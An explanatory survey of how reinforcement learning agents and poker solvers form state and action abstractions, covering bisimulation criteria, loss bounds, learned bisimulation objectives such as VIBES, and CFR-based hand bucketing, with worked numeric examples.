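# How agents and game solvers form their own abstractions, and whether abstraction arises without being designed in

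## What abstraction means for agents and game solvers

An abstraction is a coarser description of a problem that a person or a program works with in place of the detailed one. Abel (2020), in *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning*, gives the example of a hiker looking for the way back to camp, who thinks about reaching a bridge and then crossing it, and ignores the drifting clouds and the exact placing of each foot. Programs that make long series of decisions need something similar, because the possible situations and sequences of actions soon become too numerous for a computer to go through one by one. Making machines form "abstractions and concepts" was already an aim in the proposal for the 1950s Dartmouth workshop that founded artificial intelligence as a field.

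Most research on how agents and game solvers form abstractions comes from two fields, each with its own basic vocabulary. Reinforcement learning studies agents, meaning programs that learn by trial and error which actions bring reward. Game solving looks for strategies that hold up against an opponent, most famously in poker.

### States, actions and Q-values

The standard model in reinforcement learning is the Markov decision process (MDP). At each step, the agent observes the current state and picks an action. The environment then returns a numerical reward and moves to a next state. The Markov assumption is that the probabilities of what comes next depend only on the current state and action. A policy is a rule that gives an action, or probabilities over actions, for every state. The agent's goal is to find the policy that collects the most reward over time, with each reward multiplied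 by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 for every step of delay.

The Q-value of an action a in a state s, under a policy π, is the total discounted reward the agent can expect if it takes a now and follows π afterwards:

Q^π(s, a) = E[ r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + … ]

Abel illustrates the model with a small grid from a well-known textbook. It has four columns and three rows with one cell blocked, which leaves eleven states, and the agent can move up, down, left or right. The reward is 1 for entering the top-right cell, −1 for entering the cell below it, and 0 for every other move, and γ is 0.99. The shortest route from the bottom-left corner to the top-right cell takes five moves, so moving up from that corner and playing optimally afterwards has a Q-value of 0.99⁴, or about 0.961. Moving left hits the wall and wastes a step, so its Q-value is 0.99⁵, or about 0.951. An agent with correct Q-values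 under best play can behave optimally by picking the action with the largest one in each state. Here a table of 44 numbers, with one row per state, holds them all. A table becomes impractical when it would need more rows than memory can hold or than the agent could ever visit.

### Hidden information and exploitability

In poker, a player does not see the full state and faces an opponent who is trying to win. Game theorists write such a game as a tree. Each branching point belongs to a player or to chance (the deal of a card), and each end point carries payoffs. *Single Deep Counterfactual Regret Minimization* (2019) defines an information set as the points that a player cannot tell apart given their private and public information. In two-player Texas hold'em, before the shared cards come out, a player who sees only their own two cards faces 1,225 possible opposing hands, all of which belong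 to a single information set. A strategy, the counterpart of a policy, must use the same action probabilities everywhere in an information set because the player cannot know which point is the real one (*Dominated Actions in Imperfect-Information Games*, 2025).

Abstraction begins when a solver merges information sets that the player could tell apart. The information sets themselves come from the rules of the game, so they are not abstractions.

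A pair of strategies is a Nash equilibrium if neither player can gain by changing theirs alone. In a two-player zero-sum game, where one side's gain is the other's loss, any strategy can be measured by its exploitability, which *Adapting Beyond the Depth Limit* (2025) defines as how much a fully rational opponent can win against it above the value of the game. In rock-paper-scissors, whose value is zero, a player who mixes the three moves equally has an exploitability of zero. A player who chooses rock half the time and the other two moves a quarter each has an exploitability of 0.25 per round, because an opponent who always plays paper wins half the rounds and loses a quarter. Some papers, such as *Deep Counterfactual Regret Minimization* (2018), add the figures for both players, so published numbers are not always directly comparable.

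Low exploitability is a cautious target, since an equilibrium player may win less from a weak opponent than a player who specializes in exploiting that opponent. But a player who leaves equilibrium to exploit someone usually becomes exploitable too, as Brown and Sandholm point out in *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker*. Solvers normally approach equilibrium iteratively, and the standard method is counterfactual regret minimization (CFR).

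### Treating many states as one

A state abstraction is a function φ that maps each state s of the original problem to an abstract state φ(s). Usually there are far fewer abstract states than original ones. The agent chooses its action based on φ(s) alone, so it treats all states that share an abstract state the same way.

Suppose a robot has to find the exit of a room with 100 cells, and the walls may have any of 8 colours. A full state includes both the cell and the colour, so there are 800 states. If the colour doesn't affect where the robot can go or what reward it gets, φ can drop it, leaving 100 abstract states. With four moves per state, the table of Q-values shrinks from 3,200 entries to 400. The robot also needs less experience, because whatever it learns about a cell when the walls are red now applies to the same cell when they are blue.

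φ would fail if red walls meant that the exit had moved to the other side of the room. The robot would have to act identically in two situations that call for opposite moves, and no amount of training would help. Abel makes the general point that an abstraction must let the agent represent a good policy, since an agent cannot learn a policy it cannot represent. Even then, the agent may not find that policy. The next section gives the formal criteria for merging states safely.

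Game solvers merge information sets in the same way. Sandholm (2015), in *Abstraction for Solving Large Incomplete-Information Games*, calls this information abstraction, and the merged groups are called buckets. A poker solver might put many hands of similar strength into one bucket and compute a single strategy for all of them. In the solver's model, the abstraction also restricts the opponent, but a real opponent is not bound by it.

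### Fewer actions, or longer ones

An action abstraction replaces the original set of actions with a smaller or higher-level one. The simple form removes actions. For instance, no-limit poker allows a huge range of bet sizes, but a solver may consider only a handful.

The other form makes actions longer. Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999), in *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs*, introduced the option, which has become the usual way of writing down a multi-step action. An option has three parts:

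- an initiation set I, the states in which the agent may start it;
- a policy π, which picks the actions while it runs;
- a termination condition β, which gives for each state the probability that the option stops there.

Their example is opening a door. The agent can start the option wherever there is a door. The policy then has the agent reach for the knob, grasp it and turn it. The option ends when the door is open, and the agent chooses again. Because the policy selects each action based on the current state, an option can adjust to what happens along the way, which a fixed list of movements cannot do. Primitive actions, the smallest actions the environment accepts, can be treated as options that always last one step. A flat agent chooses only among primitive actions and has no built-in hierarchy. Many options aim at a subgoal, an intermediate situation such as standing in a doorway.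 Abel describes one that starts in the corner of a room and ends at either of the room's two doorways, so that a single decision covers seven primitive moves.

Using options that last several steps greatly reduces the search. A route of 30 steps with four possible moves at each step has 4³⁰ possible sequences of moves, or about 1.15 × 10¹⁸. If the agent instead has four options that each last ten steps, it makes only three choices, so there are 4³, or 64, possible sequences.

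Those 64 plans are a small fraction of what the agent could do, and the best route may not be among them. *Discovering Temporal Structure* (Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a rigid door-opening skill that fails on a stuck door needing a push and a jiggle, where an agent working with small movements might have got through. Keeping the primitive actions alongside the options removes that risk, but the agent then has eight choices at each decision, and the search may be harder than it was before the options were added. The count of 64 also assumes that a person or an algorithm has already found the four options.

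State and action abstraction often go together. If the abstract states are rooms, the natural options move the agent from one room to another.

### How much was engineered in

Whether a system formed an abstraction by itself is a question of degree, and it helps to separate four cases.

A person may choose the abstraction by hand. Sandholm recounts that early poker programs used groupings their builders drew up from knowledge of the game, and that people kept choosing bet sizes by hand for longer. In MAXQ, a reinforcement learning framework from the late 1990s, a designer writes down a hierarchy of subtasks and the agent then learns how to carry out each one.

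An algorithm written for the purpose can also compute the abstraction. In poker, it groups similar hands into buckets, but people still decide what counts as similar and how many buckets to use, given the computer's limits.

An agent can also learn an abstraction through an objective or component designed to produce it. For example, *Learning Markov State Abstractions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) derives conditions under which abstract states keep the Markov property and turns them into a training objective, which the agent applies to its own experience. Other examples are an agent with a trainable termination condition for its options and a single network that receives a goal as an extra input, even though the network's architecture shows no hierarchy. Klissarov and colleagues argue that the learning algorithm is what makes a method hierarchical, so an algorithm that introduces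 goals also introduces the hierarchy.

The remaining kind, emergent abstraction, is a by-product of general training, with no objective or component meant to produce it. *Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics* (2022) suggests how this could happen in an ordinary deep network by treating the internal features as the abstract state φ(s) and the layers after them as the part that estimates value. But any such network can be described this way, even one that gives each of the 800 room states its own internal code and so merges none of them. Researchers therefore have to measure whether states that call for the same behaviour end up with similar internal codes. General training also involves design, since people choose the reward, the architecture and the data, and a language model's training text is full of outlines and step-by-step instructions that humans wrote.

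### Representing, using and reusing

Suppose a network has learned to leave the room with the coloured walls, and someone claims it has the right abstraction. The claim could mean at least three things, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

The weakest claim is that the network represents the abstraction. The usual tool is a probe, a small classifier that researchers train to read some fact, such as the robot's cell, from the network's internal activations. If the probe succeeds, the activations contain that information, and *Representation in large language models* (2025) reasonably concludes that the network is in a position to use it. The network may not do so, however, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that activations can hold leftovers from earlier processing that no later computation uses. A probe that reads the robot's cell therefore doesn't prove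 that the robot steers by it, and the robot may ignore wall colour even when a probe can read it.

Researchers have to intervene on the network to show that it acts on the abstraction. *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026) describes one approach, which is to remove a property from the activations and see whether behaviour changes. Another is to swap activations between situations. If researchers record the activations from one cell with red walls and insert them when the robot stands in the same cell with blue walls, its move should stay the same. If they insert activations from a cell where the right move is different, the move should change accordingly. The second test is needed because the robot would also pass the first if the network made no use of those activations. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability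 Needs a Logic of Inference*, distinguish showing that a component matters from showing what it does, and they warn that the rest of a network can partly compensate for damage, which distorts the measured effect.

Multi-step actions, called options, raise the further difficulty that behavior alone cannot show whether an agent uses them. Sutton and colleagues observe that any policy over options determines a flat policy, one over primitive actions. A flat agent with enough memory could therefore make exactly the same moves as an agent with options. If a robot walks smoothly to the doorway and then to the exit, its path does not show that it treats the doorway as a subgoal. Better evidence would be an internal signal that marks the choice of doorway before the robot sets off, and that redirects the whole stretch of walking when researchers alter it.

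Reuse is the most demanding of the three. Testing it means giving the agent a new task, for example by moving the exit or putting the robot in another building, and comparing its learning with that of an agent that lacks the abstraction. Klissarov and colleagues caution that discovering a hierarchy can take more experience and computation than solving the original task with a flat agent, so the effort may be worthwhile only if the agent reuses the hierarchy on many later tasks.

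### Three views and the questions between them

Researchers disagree about where abstractions should come from. Some would compute them with an explicit algorithm that shrinks the problem before another program solves it. Others would build agents that discover abstractions from experience, using objectives or components designed for that purpose. A third group would rely on general training, expecting a capable enough network to form whatever groupings and larger steps the problem requires.

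Much of the disagreement is about what general training produces. Do trained networks group situations by what matters for the decision, rather than by surface features such as wall colour? Do networks that only ever choose the next small action form subgoals along the way? Do language models, which produce text one small piece at a time, form higher-level steps of their own and then rely on them? If the answers are mostly yes, the special machinery of the other two views is justified only if it saves computation or offers guarantees. If they are mostly no, a network that performs well may be relying on many narrow responses, and there would be little reason to expect its skill to carry over when the task changes.

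## Grouping states by rules that guarantee a good policy

The first of the three views treats an abstraction as something to compute, with a proof that the agent loses little or nothing by relying on it. The proof usually covers the case where a program solves the smaller problem that φ produces and the agent uses the resulting policy in the original one. It bounds how much less reward the agent gets than it would with the best policy for the original problem. Such guarantees are strongest for a single agent, because there is no opponent to steer play towards states that φ has grouped together.

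Dean and Givan's *Model Minimization in Markov Decision Processes* gives an algorithm for finding the coarsest grouping in which all states in a group have the same immediate rewards and, for each action, the same chance of moving into each other group. An agent can plan with these groups without losing any reward. Take a 10-by-10 grid in which entering any cell of the top row gives the same reward and ends the task. The algorithm can start by grouping cells with the same immediate rewards, which separates the second row from the rows below it. It then splits any group whose members differ in their chance of moving into some other group. The third row splits off next, because moving up from it leads into the second row, while moving up from lower rows does not. The splitting stops when every row is its own group. Left-right position never matters, so the 100 cells shrink to ten abstract states,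 and the best policy for those ten is also best in the full grid.

### Five criteria, from finest to coarsest

*Towards a Unified Theory of State Abstraction for MDPs* (Li, Walsh and Littman, 2006) brought many such schemes into one framework, based on what two states must share before a program may merge them. Three of its five criteria mark the main steps. The formulas below follow *Do LLMs Build World Representations?* (Li, Cao and Cheung), which uses the criteria to probe language models.

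The finest criterion preserves the model. A program may merge states s₁ and s₂ only if, for every action a and every abstract state x,

R(s₁, a) = R(s₂, a) and Σ P(s′ | s₁, a) = Σ P(s′ | s₂, a),

where R is the reward, P is the probability of the next state s′, and both sums run over all s′ with φ(s′) = x. A grouping that satisfies this is a bisimulation. In the room with coloured walls, two states with the robot in the same cell pass the test even if the walls change colour at random after every step, because the sums count only which group comes next. The criterion discards details that never affect reward, now or later. What remains is a complete smaller problem, in which the agent can still predict what its actions will lead to.

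A coarser criterion preserves Q-values under best play, written Q*:

Q*(s₁, a) = Q*(s₂, a) for every action a.

Suppose pulling a lever in one state gives a reward of 0.9 and ends the task. In another state, the same pull gives no reward but leads to a state where the agent receives a reward of 1 on the next step. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, both pulls have a value of 0.9. If the other actions also match in value, the program may merge the two states, although a bisimulation would have to keep them separate. The agent can still determine each action's value from the merged state, but it can no longer predict what will happen next.

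The coarsest criterion preserves just the best action:

π*(s₁) = π*(s₂).

It discards how much that action is worth, and everything about the alternatives.

Of the other two criteria, one falls between bisimulation and Q* and requires grouped states to have equal Q-values under every policy. The other falls between Q* and π* and requires them to have the same best action with the same value, but ignores the values of worse actions. In *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs*, Walsh, Li and Littman list the guarantees an agent has under each criterion, both when it plans with a known model and when it uses Q-learning. Q-learning is the standard method that adjusts each Q-value towards the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best next action.

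| What merged states share | Planning in the abstract problem | Q-learning on abstract states |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rewards and transitions between groups | Optimal policy | Converges to an optimal policy |
| Q-values under every policy | Optimal policy | Converges to an optimal policy |
| Q-values under best play | Optimal policy | Converges to an optimal policy |
| Best action and its value | Optimal policy | May not converge unless behaviour stays fixed, but the resulting policy is optimal |
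| Best action only | Can be worse than optimal | Can settle on a worse policy |

The entry in the fourth row is odd because a bad action may have different values in the merged states. Q-learning averages these values, and the average depends on how often the agent visits each state, so it shifts as the agent's behaviour changes.

### Why the best action is not enough

A three-state example shows why the failure in the last row occurs even though every merged state keeps its correct action. From s₀, moving left leads to s₁ and moving right leads to s₂, with no reward for either move. In both s₁ and s₂, the best action is to move right, which ends the task and gives a reward of 10 in s₁ and 1 in s₂. Moving left in either state gives no reward.

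The π* criterion allows a program to merge s₁ and s₂ into one abstract state X, and the agent will still act optimally in X. But both moves from s₀ now lead to X. If the program weights the two states equally, moving right in X appears to give a reward of 5.5, and with γ = 0.9 both moves from s₀ appear to be worth 4.95. In fact, the move to s₁ is worth 9 and the move to s₂ is worth 0.9. The abstract problem gives no basis for choosing between them, and a wrong guess loses 8.1. If the move to s₂ also gives an extra reward of 0.1, the best actions are unchanged, so the merger is still allowed, but the solver now values the move to s₂ at 5.05 and the move to s₁ at 4.95, and therefore always chooses the worse move.

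The best policy, going left in s₀ and right in X, is still available in the abstract problem. But the agent can fail to find it, because planning and Q-learning both work backwards from the values of later states, and merging states has made those values wrong. Li, Walsh and Littman note that methods that search over whole policies may still succeed. Such a method would try going left and then right, receive a discounted reward of 9, and keep that policy.

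### Merging states that are nearly alike

Exact equality is a severe demand. In a realistic problem, perhaps no two states have precisely the same Q-values, and then the Q* criterion merges nothing. Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman (2017), in *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction*, relaxed it by allowing a program to merge two states if their Q* values differ by at most ε for every action. They proved that the resulting policy loses at most

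2ε / (1 − γ)²

from any starting state, when rewards lie between 0 and 1.

The formula comes from three steps. Solving the abstract problem gives Q-values that are off by at most ε/(1 − γ). The action with the highest estimated value can be worse than the true best action by at most twice that error, since the solver may overestimate the first and underestimate the second. The agent may make such a mistake at every time step, and summing the discounted losses adds another factor of 1/(1 − γ).

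With γ = 0.9, the largest total reward any policy could collect is 10. A tolerance of ε = 0.01 limits the loss to 2, so in a state worth 8 under best play the agent is sure of at least 6. A tolerance of 0.05 raises the bound to 10, the largest possible total, so it guarantees nothing. The bound also weakens quickly as the agent looks further ahead. At γ = 0.99, a tolerance of 0.01 gives a bound of 200, twice the largest possible total of 100.

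Merging states with nearly equal rewards and transitions has a much looser bound, although in its exact form this criterion is the stricter one. Small errors in the probabilities of many different next states can add up, so the number of states enters the formula:

2ε (1 + γ(|S| − 1)) / (1 − γ)³.

For the 800 states of the coloured room and γ = 0.9, ε must be below about 0.000007 for the bound to guarantee anything. These are worst-case figures, and a real abstraction may lose far less. Abel and colleagues found that approximate merging made simulated problems smaller with a limited loss of reward.

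In 2025, *On the relation of bisimulation, model irrelevance, and corresponding regret bounds* gave the first bounds on lost reward for policies based on approximate bisimulation. It compares two ways of turning an abstract policy back into one for the original problem, and one has both a stronger guarantee and clearly better results on test problems. The paper also treats bisimulation as coarser than the model-preserving criterion, whereas *Compositional Behavioral Semantics for State Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) derives model-preserving abstractions directly from bisimulations. The two papers probably disagree because they define the terms differently. Under the exact formula given above, bisimulation and the model-preserving criterion are equivalent.

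*Approximate State Abstraction for Markov Games* (2024) extends the approach of Abel and colleagues to two-player zero-sum games, such as a simplified soccer match, and bounds how far the resulting pair of strategies can be from equilibrium. Merging information sets in games with hidden information raises different problems.

### From criteria to training objectives

A robot with a camera has no table of states to merge. Researchers who wanted to keep the theory therefore turned the criteria into objectives for neural networks, which replace each image with a list of numbers, or code. States that should count as the same ought to receive nearby codes, and for that a yes-or-no test of equivalence is of little use. A bisimulation metric supplies a distance instead. In a slightly simplified form of the version in Rosas (2026), in *Adaptive state-action abstractions via rate-distortion*, the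 distance between states s and t is

d(s, t) = maxₐ [ |R(s, a) − R(t, a)| + γ W(P(· | s, a), P(· | t, a)) ].

W is the Wasserstein distance, the least average distance that probability must move to turn one distribution over next states into the other, with d measuring the distance between next states. This defines d in terms of itself, but updating d repeatedly converges to a distance that is zero for bisimilar states. In the three-state example, s₁ and s₂ are 9 apart. Two earlier states that give no reward, one leading only to s₁ and the other only to s₂, are 0.9 × 9 = 8.1 apart, and one step further back the distance is 7.29.

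*Learning Invariant Representations for Reinforcement Learning without Reconstruction* (2020) introduced deep bisimulation for control (DBC), which trains a network to encode states so that distances between codes match these distances between states. Training adjusts the network until the distance between two states' codes matches the difference in their rewards plus the discounted difference in what comes next. A standard reinforcement learning method then learns a policy on the codes. The rival approach trains a network to reconstruct the image from the code, so the code has to include every visual detail, such as individual leaves and clouds. However, DBC depends heavily on the reward signal. *Towards Robust Bisimulation Metric Learning* (2021) examines rewards that are mostly zero or constant. If an agent has never seen a reward, it would estimate the distance between every pair of states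 as zero, and the objective would push all states onto one code.

Computing W also takes a lot of compute, since each comparison requires solving an optimization problem. *Compositional Behavioral Semantics* explains why a network that learns to predict its own next code and the reward can recover a bisimulation without computing any distances.

Freed, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Distractor-Robust Reinforcement Learning via Variational Bisimulation*, used this kind of approach in a method called VIBES. The code produced by the encoder must contain enough information to predict the reward, and to predict the next code as accurately as a second network that has access to everything the agent has seen. If the encoder drops something that matters, the second network predicts better, and training to reduce this gap pushes the encoder to keep the missing information.

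Freed and colleagues tested VIBES on six simulated control tasks with videos playing in the background, changing body colours and a shifting camera. After 500,000 steps its average score was 701. DreamerV3, which learns a model of the world by reconstructing its observations, scored 277. DBC scored 68 and another method based on bisimulation scored 599, so the criterion alone explains little of the result, and much depends on how a method is trained to meet it. When they kept the VIBES architecture but replaced its objective with reconstruction, the average fell to 417, although reconstruction did better on one of the six tasks.

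A second experiment, with a robot arm in front of real indoor scenes, shows the grouping more directly. VIBES performed about as well as DreamerV3 with less than a third as many parameters. For each video frame, the researchers then found the five frames from other episodes with the closest codes. On a cube-lifting task, 41% of those neighbours shared the original frame's background under DreamerV3, compared with 8% under VIBES. A code with no information about the background would give about 1%.

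Little of the original guarantee still holds when a neural network learns the abstraction. Freed and colleagues prove that the best solutions to their objective are bisimulations whenever the encoder can meet both prediction conditions exactly. Their own encoder can't do so because it adds noise, and they give no bound on the lost reward. The objective also doesn't reward the encoder for discarding information, since a code containing the agent's entire history would satisfy it too. The pressure to discard the background comes from the code's limited capacity, which the theory doesn't cover. The evidence that the method finds a good abstraction is therefore experimental.

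Which states count as equivalent also depends on the agent's actions. In *Temporally Abstract Bisimulation in Learned World Models*, Huang, Freed and Choset (2026) give the example of a driver who plans one turn at a time and must keep track of the current lane. If the driver instead has a single skill for driving to the grocery store, a rough idea of where the car is in the city is enough. They prove that when an agent chains its multi-step actions into longer ones, the coarsest safe grouping stays the same or becomes coarser. The guarantee covers only policies built from those actions, so a policy can still be poor if the actions are poor.

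The experiments fit the theorem. A simulated four-legged robot learned to cross a maze with skills lasting either 5 or 20 steps. In one comparison, the model with 20-step skills had 56 bits in its abstract state, while a model with 5-step skills and a looser limit on information had 121, but probes recovered the robot's position more accurately from the 56-bit state. When the number of bits was equal, the abstract state for longer skills contained less information about joint angles and speeds, which the planner no longer needed.

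Value equivalence relaxes the demand on the agent's model of the world. Planning methods use the model mainly for one calculation, the Bellman update, which estimates a state's value as the expected reward plus the discounted value of the next state:

(T v)(s) = E[ r + γ v(s′) ].

Under the principle, which Huang and colleagues credit to Grimm and colleagues (2020), a learned model only has to give the same updates as the real environment for a chosen set of policies and value functions. If none of those value functions depends on wall colour, the model may get the colour wrong or leave it out. The best-known program that works in a similar way is DeepMind's MuZero, which learned Go, chess, shogi and Atari games. Its internal model learns to predict rewards, values and promising moves, and does not have to reproduce the board or the screen. The choice of set matters, because a model that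 is adequate for the policies an agent uses today may mislead it when it considers a very different one.

### What the guarantee costs

In *A Theory of State Abstraction for Reinforcement Learning*, Abel asks not only for a guarantee about the final policy but also that an agent be able to find the abstraction efficiently and that using it save time or data. These last two are hard to achieve with the exact criteria. Merging states by their Q* values requires knowing those values, and an agent that knows them can already act optimally. Bisimulation requires the true rewards and transition probabilities, which a learning agent also lacks at the start. Abel and colleagues concede that, for this reason, exact abstraction often defeats its own purpose, and Jong and Stone object that discovering structure is harder than learning policies.

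One response is to find an abstraction once and reuse it. Jong and Stone proposed finding abstractions in easy problems and applying them to hard ones. Walsh and colleagues developed this into a general procedure that solves several small tasks, finds the features that matter in any of them, and ignores all the others in the next task. Their example is a grid world whose states also include a colour and a counter, each with d possible values. The counter never matters, and the colour affects only the penalty for changing the colour, which a sensible agent has no reason to do. With d = 10, each grid position corresponds to 100 states. Merging by Q* reduces these to 10, because the penalty still differs by colour, while merging by the best action and its value reduces them to one. The π* criterion also drops one of the position coordinates, and planning in the new task then produces a poor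 policy. Even with the sound criteria, the procedure may discard a feature that matters if it has seen too few source tasks or the new task is unusual.

Rosas suggests that an agent can start with a coarse abstraction and refine it while learning. The basis is a bound that splits the error in the agent's value estimates into two parts:

value error ≤ (learning error + abstraction error) / (1 − γ).

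The learning error measures how far the agent is from solving the abstract problem, and the abstraction error measures the inaccuracy caused by merging states. If the first is 0.5 and the second 0.1, a finer abstraction would help little, so the agent should keep practising. Once the learning error drops below 0.1, more practice helps little, and the agent should refine the abstraction. Rosas's version also merges actions that play the same role in different states, such as moving the left or right leg forward, depending on which is free. So far the tests cover only problems small enough to write out as tables, and the rule requires an estimate of how different the states are.

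The smallest abstraction can also be hard to compute, even with full knowledge of the problem. Konidaris (2019), in *On the necessity of abstraction*, notes that model minimization is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every case efficiently. The result cited there, by Even-Dar and Mansour, is about approximate merging. For exact merging, Dean and Givan's splitting procedure is fast enough whenever a computer can list all the states. Approximate merging is harder because two states can both be close to a third without being close to each other. With a tolerance of 0.05, a state worth 0.50 can join one worth 0.54, and that one can join a state worth 0.58, but all three cannot share a group. A program has to decide where to divide the states, and the number of possible divisions grows very quickly with the number of states and actions.

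*State Abstractions for Lifelong Reinforcement Learning* avoids this problem by using only transitive criteria, under which a state that matches a second state also matches everything the second one matches. For example, if a program rounds every value down to a multiple of 0.05, the first two states round to 0.50 and the third rounds to 0.55, so there is only one way to group them. The program may end up with more groups than necessary, but it finds them quickly.

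The last difficulty is that an abstraction depends on the reward. One that ignores wall colour works for a robot looking for the exit but fails if the robot's next job is to stop in a red room. Freed and colleagues list among the limits of VIBES that the agent must relearn its codes when the reward changes. The lifelong-learning paper defines a class of abstractions that hold, with high probability, across a distribution of tasks, and Huang and colleagues train a single encoder for every goal in their training set. But an abstraction that serves several goals must keep every distinction that any of them needs. As the goals become more varied, it comes closer to the full state and saves less.

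Konidaris argues that an abstraction is meant to be specific to one task. AlphaZero, DeepMind's chess program, learned to play without human games, but people had already done part of the work by giving it an 8-by-8 board and a list of legal moves. A general-purpose robot would receive only camera images and could act only by driving its motors. It needs such detailed input and control because it may later have to juggle or drive, but nearly all of that detail is a hindrance in chess. The same position looks different under other lighting, from another angle or with another set of pieces. Nobody can build the right description of every future task into the robot, so Konidaris concludes that it must construct one for each new problem. By this argument, general intelligence requires relearning an abstraction when the reward changes, though the argument offers no way to reduce the effort involved.

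The argument also leaves open whether the robot needs an algorithm designed to group states. Konidaris points out that a deep network bases its policy only on its final layer, after the earlier layers have heavily processed the input, and suggests that such networks probably succeed at least partly because they form state abstractions along the way. If so, an agent might find a suitable grouping without using any of the five criteria, but it would lack the proofs that come with them.

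## Programs that shrink a game before solving it

Game solvers compute their abstractions with explicit algorithms, but for most of their history they too have had no proof that the resulting abstractions would be good. They have still produced the first view's most impressive successes. The game tree of two-player no-limit Texas hold'em has about 10¹⁶⁵ nodes, far more than any computer could visit. The program Libratus nevertheless reached superhuman strength in it, and a later program, Pluribus, did so in the version with more than two players. Abstraction was crucial to both, according to *Domain-Independent Game Abstraction using Word Embedding Techniques* (Kim and Sandholm, 2026).

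Sandholm divides the approach into three stages. A program first builds a smaller game that is strategically similar to the original. It then computes an approximate equilibrium of the smaller game. Finally, it maps the resulting strategy back to the original game. During play, it finds the bucket that contains its hand, matches the opponent's bets to bets in the smaller game, and picks an action according to the probabilities it has stored for that situation.

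A poker game from *RL-CFR* (Li, Fang and Huang, 2024) can illustrate how putting the wrong hands in one bucket lowers a player's winnings. Player 1 holds a jack or a king with equal chance, and player 2 always holds a queen. Each has put one chip in the pot and has two left. Player 1 can check, in which case the higher card wins, or go all-in, in which case player 2 must call or fold. In equilibrium, player 1 always goes all-in with the king and half the time with the jack, player 2 calls half the time, and player 1 gains 0.5 chips per hand on average. If a solver puts the jack and the king in one bucket, player 1 must go all-in equally often with both. Player 2 can then break even by always calling, so player 1's average gain falls to zero.

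### Solving the small game

Counterfactual regret minimization (CFR) handles the second stage. The program starts with an arbitrary strategy for both players and goes through the game many times. On each pass t, it computes for every information set I and action a how much better the player would have done by always choosing a there:

r^t(I, a) = v^t(I, a) − v^t(I).

Here v^t(I) is the value of the current strategy at I, and v^t(I, a) is its value if the player switches to a at that point. Both are counterfactual values, which means that they weight each outcome by the chance that the cards and the opponent bring play to I, as if the player had been trying to get there. The program adds up these regrets over all passes so far to get R^T(I, a). It then sets the next strategy by regret matching, which gives each action a probability in proportion to its positive regret:

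σ^(T+1)(I, a) = max(R^T(I, a), 0) / Σ_b max(R^T(I, b), 0).

If the totals are 3 for calling, 1 for raising and −2 for folding, then on the next pass the player calls 75% of the time, raises 25% and never folds. If no total is positive, the player chooses each action with equal probability.

In the game with the jack and the king, suppose player 2 currently calls only a quarter of the time. Going all-in with the jack then breaks even, while checking loses a chip, so regret for not bluffing builds up and player 1 bluffs more. Player 2 then starts to regret folding and calls more, until bluffing is worse than checking again. The strategies can keep swinging like this, but their average over all passes approaches equilibrium. The guaranteed bound on the average's error shrinks in proportion to 1/√T, where T is the number of passes, so halving it takes four times as many passes.

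The program has to store a running total for every action at every information set. For limit hold'em, the much smaller version with fixed bet sizes, these totals would take 523 terabytes of memory, a figure Fu, Liu and colleagues (2025) cite in *No-Regret Strategy Solving in Imperfect-Information Games via Pre-Trained Embedding*. With buckets, the program stores one set of totals per bucket.

### From suits to earth mover's distance

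The first poker programs used hand-made groupings. GameShrink, a later algorithm by Gilpin and Sandholm, merges situations without any loss. It works on a tree that records the cards players receive but not the betting. If two cards lead to the same payoffs in every corresponding continuation, GameShrink merges them, and an equilibrium of the smaller game is also an equilibrium of the original. In poker, most of the savings come from the suits, because no suit outranks another. All six pairs of aces are equivalent in hold'em, for example, and merging such hands reduces the 1,326 possible two-card starting hands to 169 classes.

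Lossless merging was enough to solve Rhode Island hold'em, a research game with 3.1 billion nodes, but it is not enough for Texas hold'em. *KrwEmd* (Fu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) reports that 2.4 billion classes remain on the last betting round after lossless merging. Solvers therefore also have to merge hands that are not equivalent, which requires a measure of how different they are.

The obvious measure is expected hand strength, roughly how often the hand wins once all the cards are out. A clustering algorithm such as k-means then groups hands with similar values. But an average doesn't show how a hand may develop. A hand that is certain to be medium on the next round can have the same average as one that is equally likely to become weak or strong, yet a good player bets them differently.

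Potential-aware abstraction keeps that difference. The algorithm starts with the final round, grouping hands into buckets by strength. It then describes each hand in the round before by its probabilities of ending up in each bucket, groups hands with similar probabilities, and works back towards the start. It compares two sets of probabilities using the earth mover's distance, which measures how far probability must move to turn one set into the other. This is the same as the Wasserstein distance in the bisimulation metric.

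With weak, medium and strong buckets one step apart, the hand that is certain to be medium has probabilities (0, 1, 0) and the risky hand has (0.5, 0, 0.5). Each half of the risky hand's probability must move one step to match the certain hand, so the distance between them is 1. A hand with probabilities (0.1, 0.8, 0.1) is only 0.2 from the certain hand and would probably be grouped with it.

Kim and Sandholm report that Libratus and Pluribus both used this method to group cards into buckets. Libratus also recomputed parts of its strategy during play and refined its set of bets, so its victory over four top professionals can't be credited to the card buckets alone.

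In practice, solvers combine potential-aware clustering with imperfect recall, in which the abstract player forgets details from earlier rounds. This frees memory for finer distinctions on the current round. But a method that ignores all earlier rounds can distinguish at most 20,687 classes of hands on the last round of hold'em. KrwEmd, a method by Fu, Yin and colleagues, raises that limit to 577 million by describing a hand by its chances of losing, tying and winning on the current round and on each earlier one. It measures the distance between two hands as a weighted sum of the earth mover's distances for each round, then clusters the hands with k-means. In a small poker game with 40 cards and three betting rounds, it produced less exploitable strategies than both expected-strength and potential-aware clustering with the same number of buckets. The best version gave the current round by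 far the most weight.

Fu, Liu and colleagues object to putting each hand in a single bucket. If the shared cards include the jack and queen of spades, a player with a pair of nines who holds the ace and nine of spades has a similar hand to one with a pair of tens who holds the ace and ten of spades. But only the second hand can become a straight flush if the king of spades comes. A program that puts the two hands in separate buckets ignores their similarity, while one that puts them in the same bucket has to play them the same way. Their Embedding CFR method stores a limited number of shared strategies, which they call advisors, and gives each hand its own mixture of them. One hand might use 70% of the first advisor's strategy and 30% of the second's, while a similar hand uses 60% and 40%. The program passes regrets back to the advisors in the same proportions.

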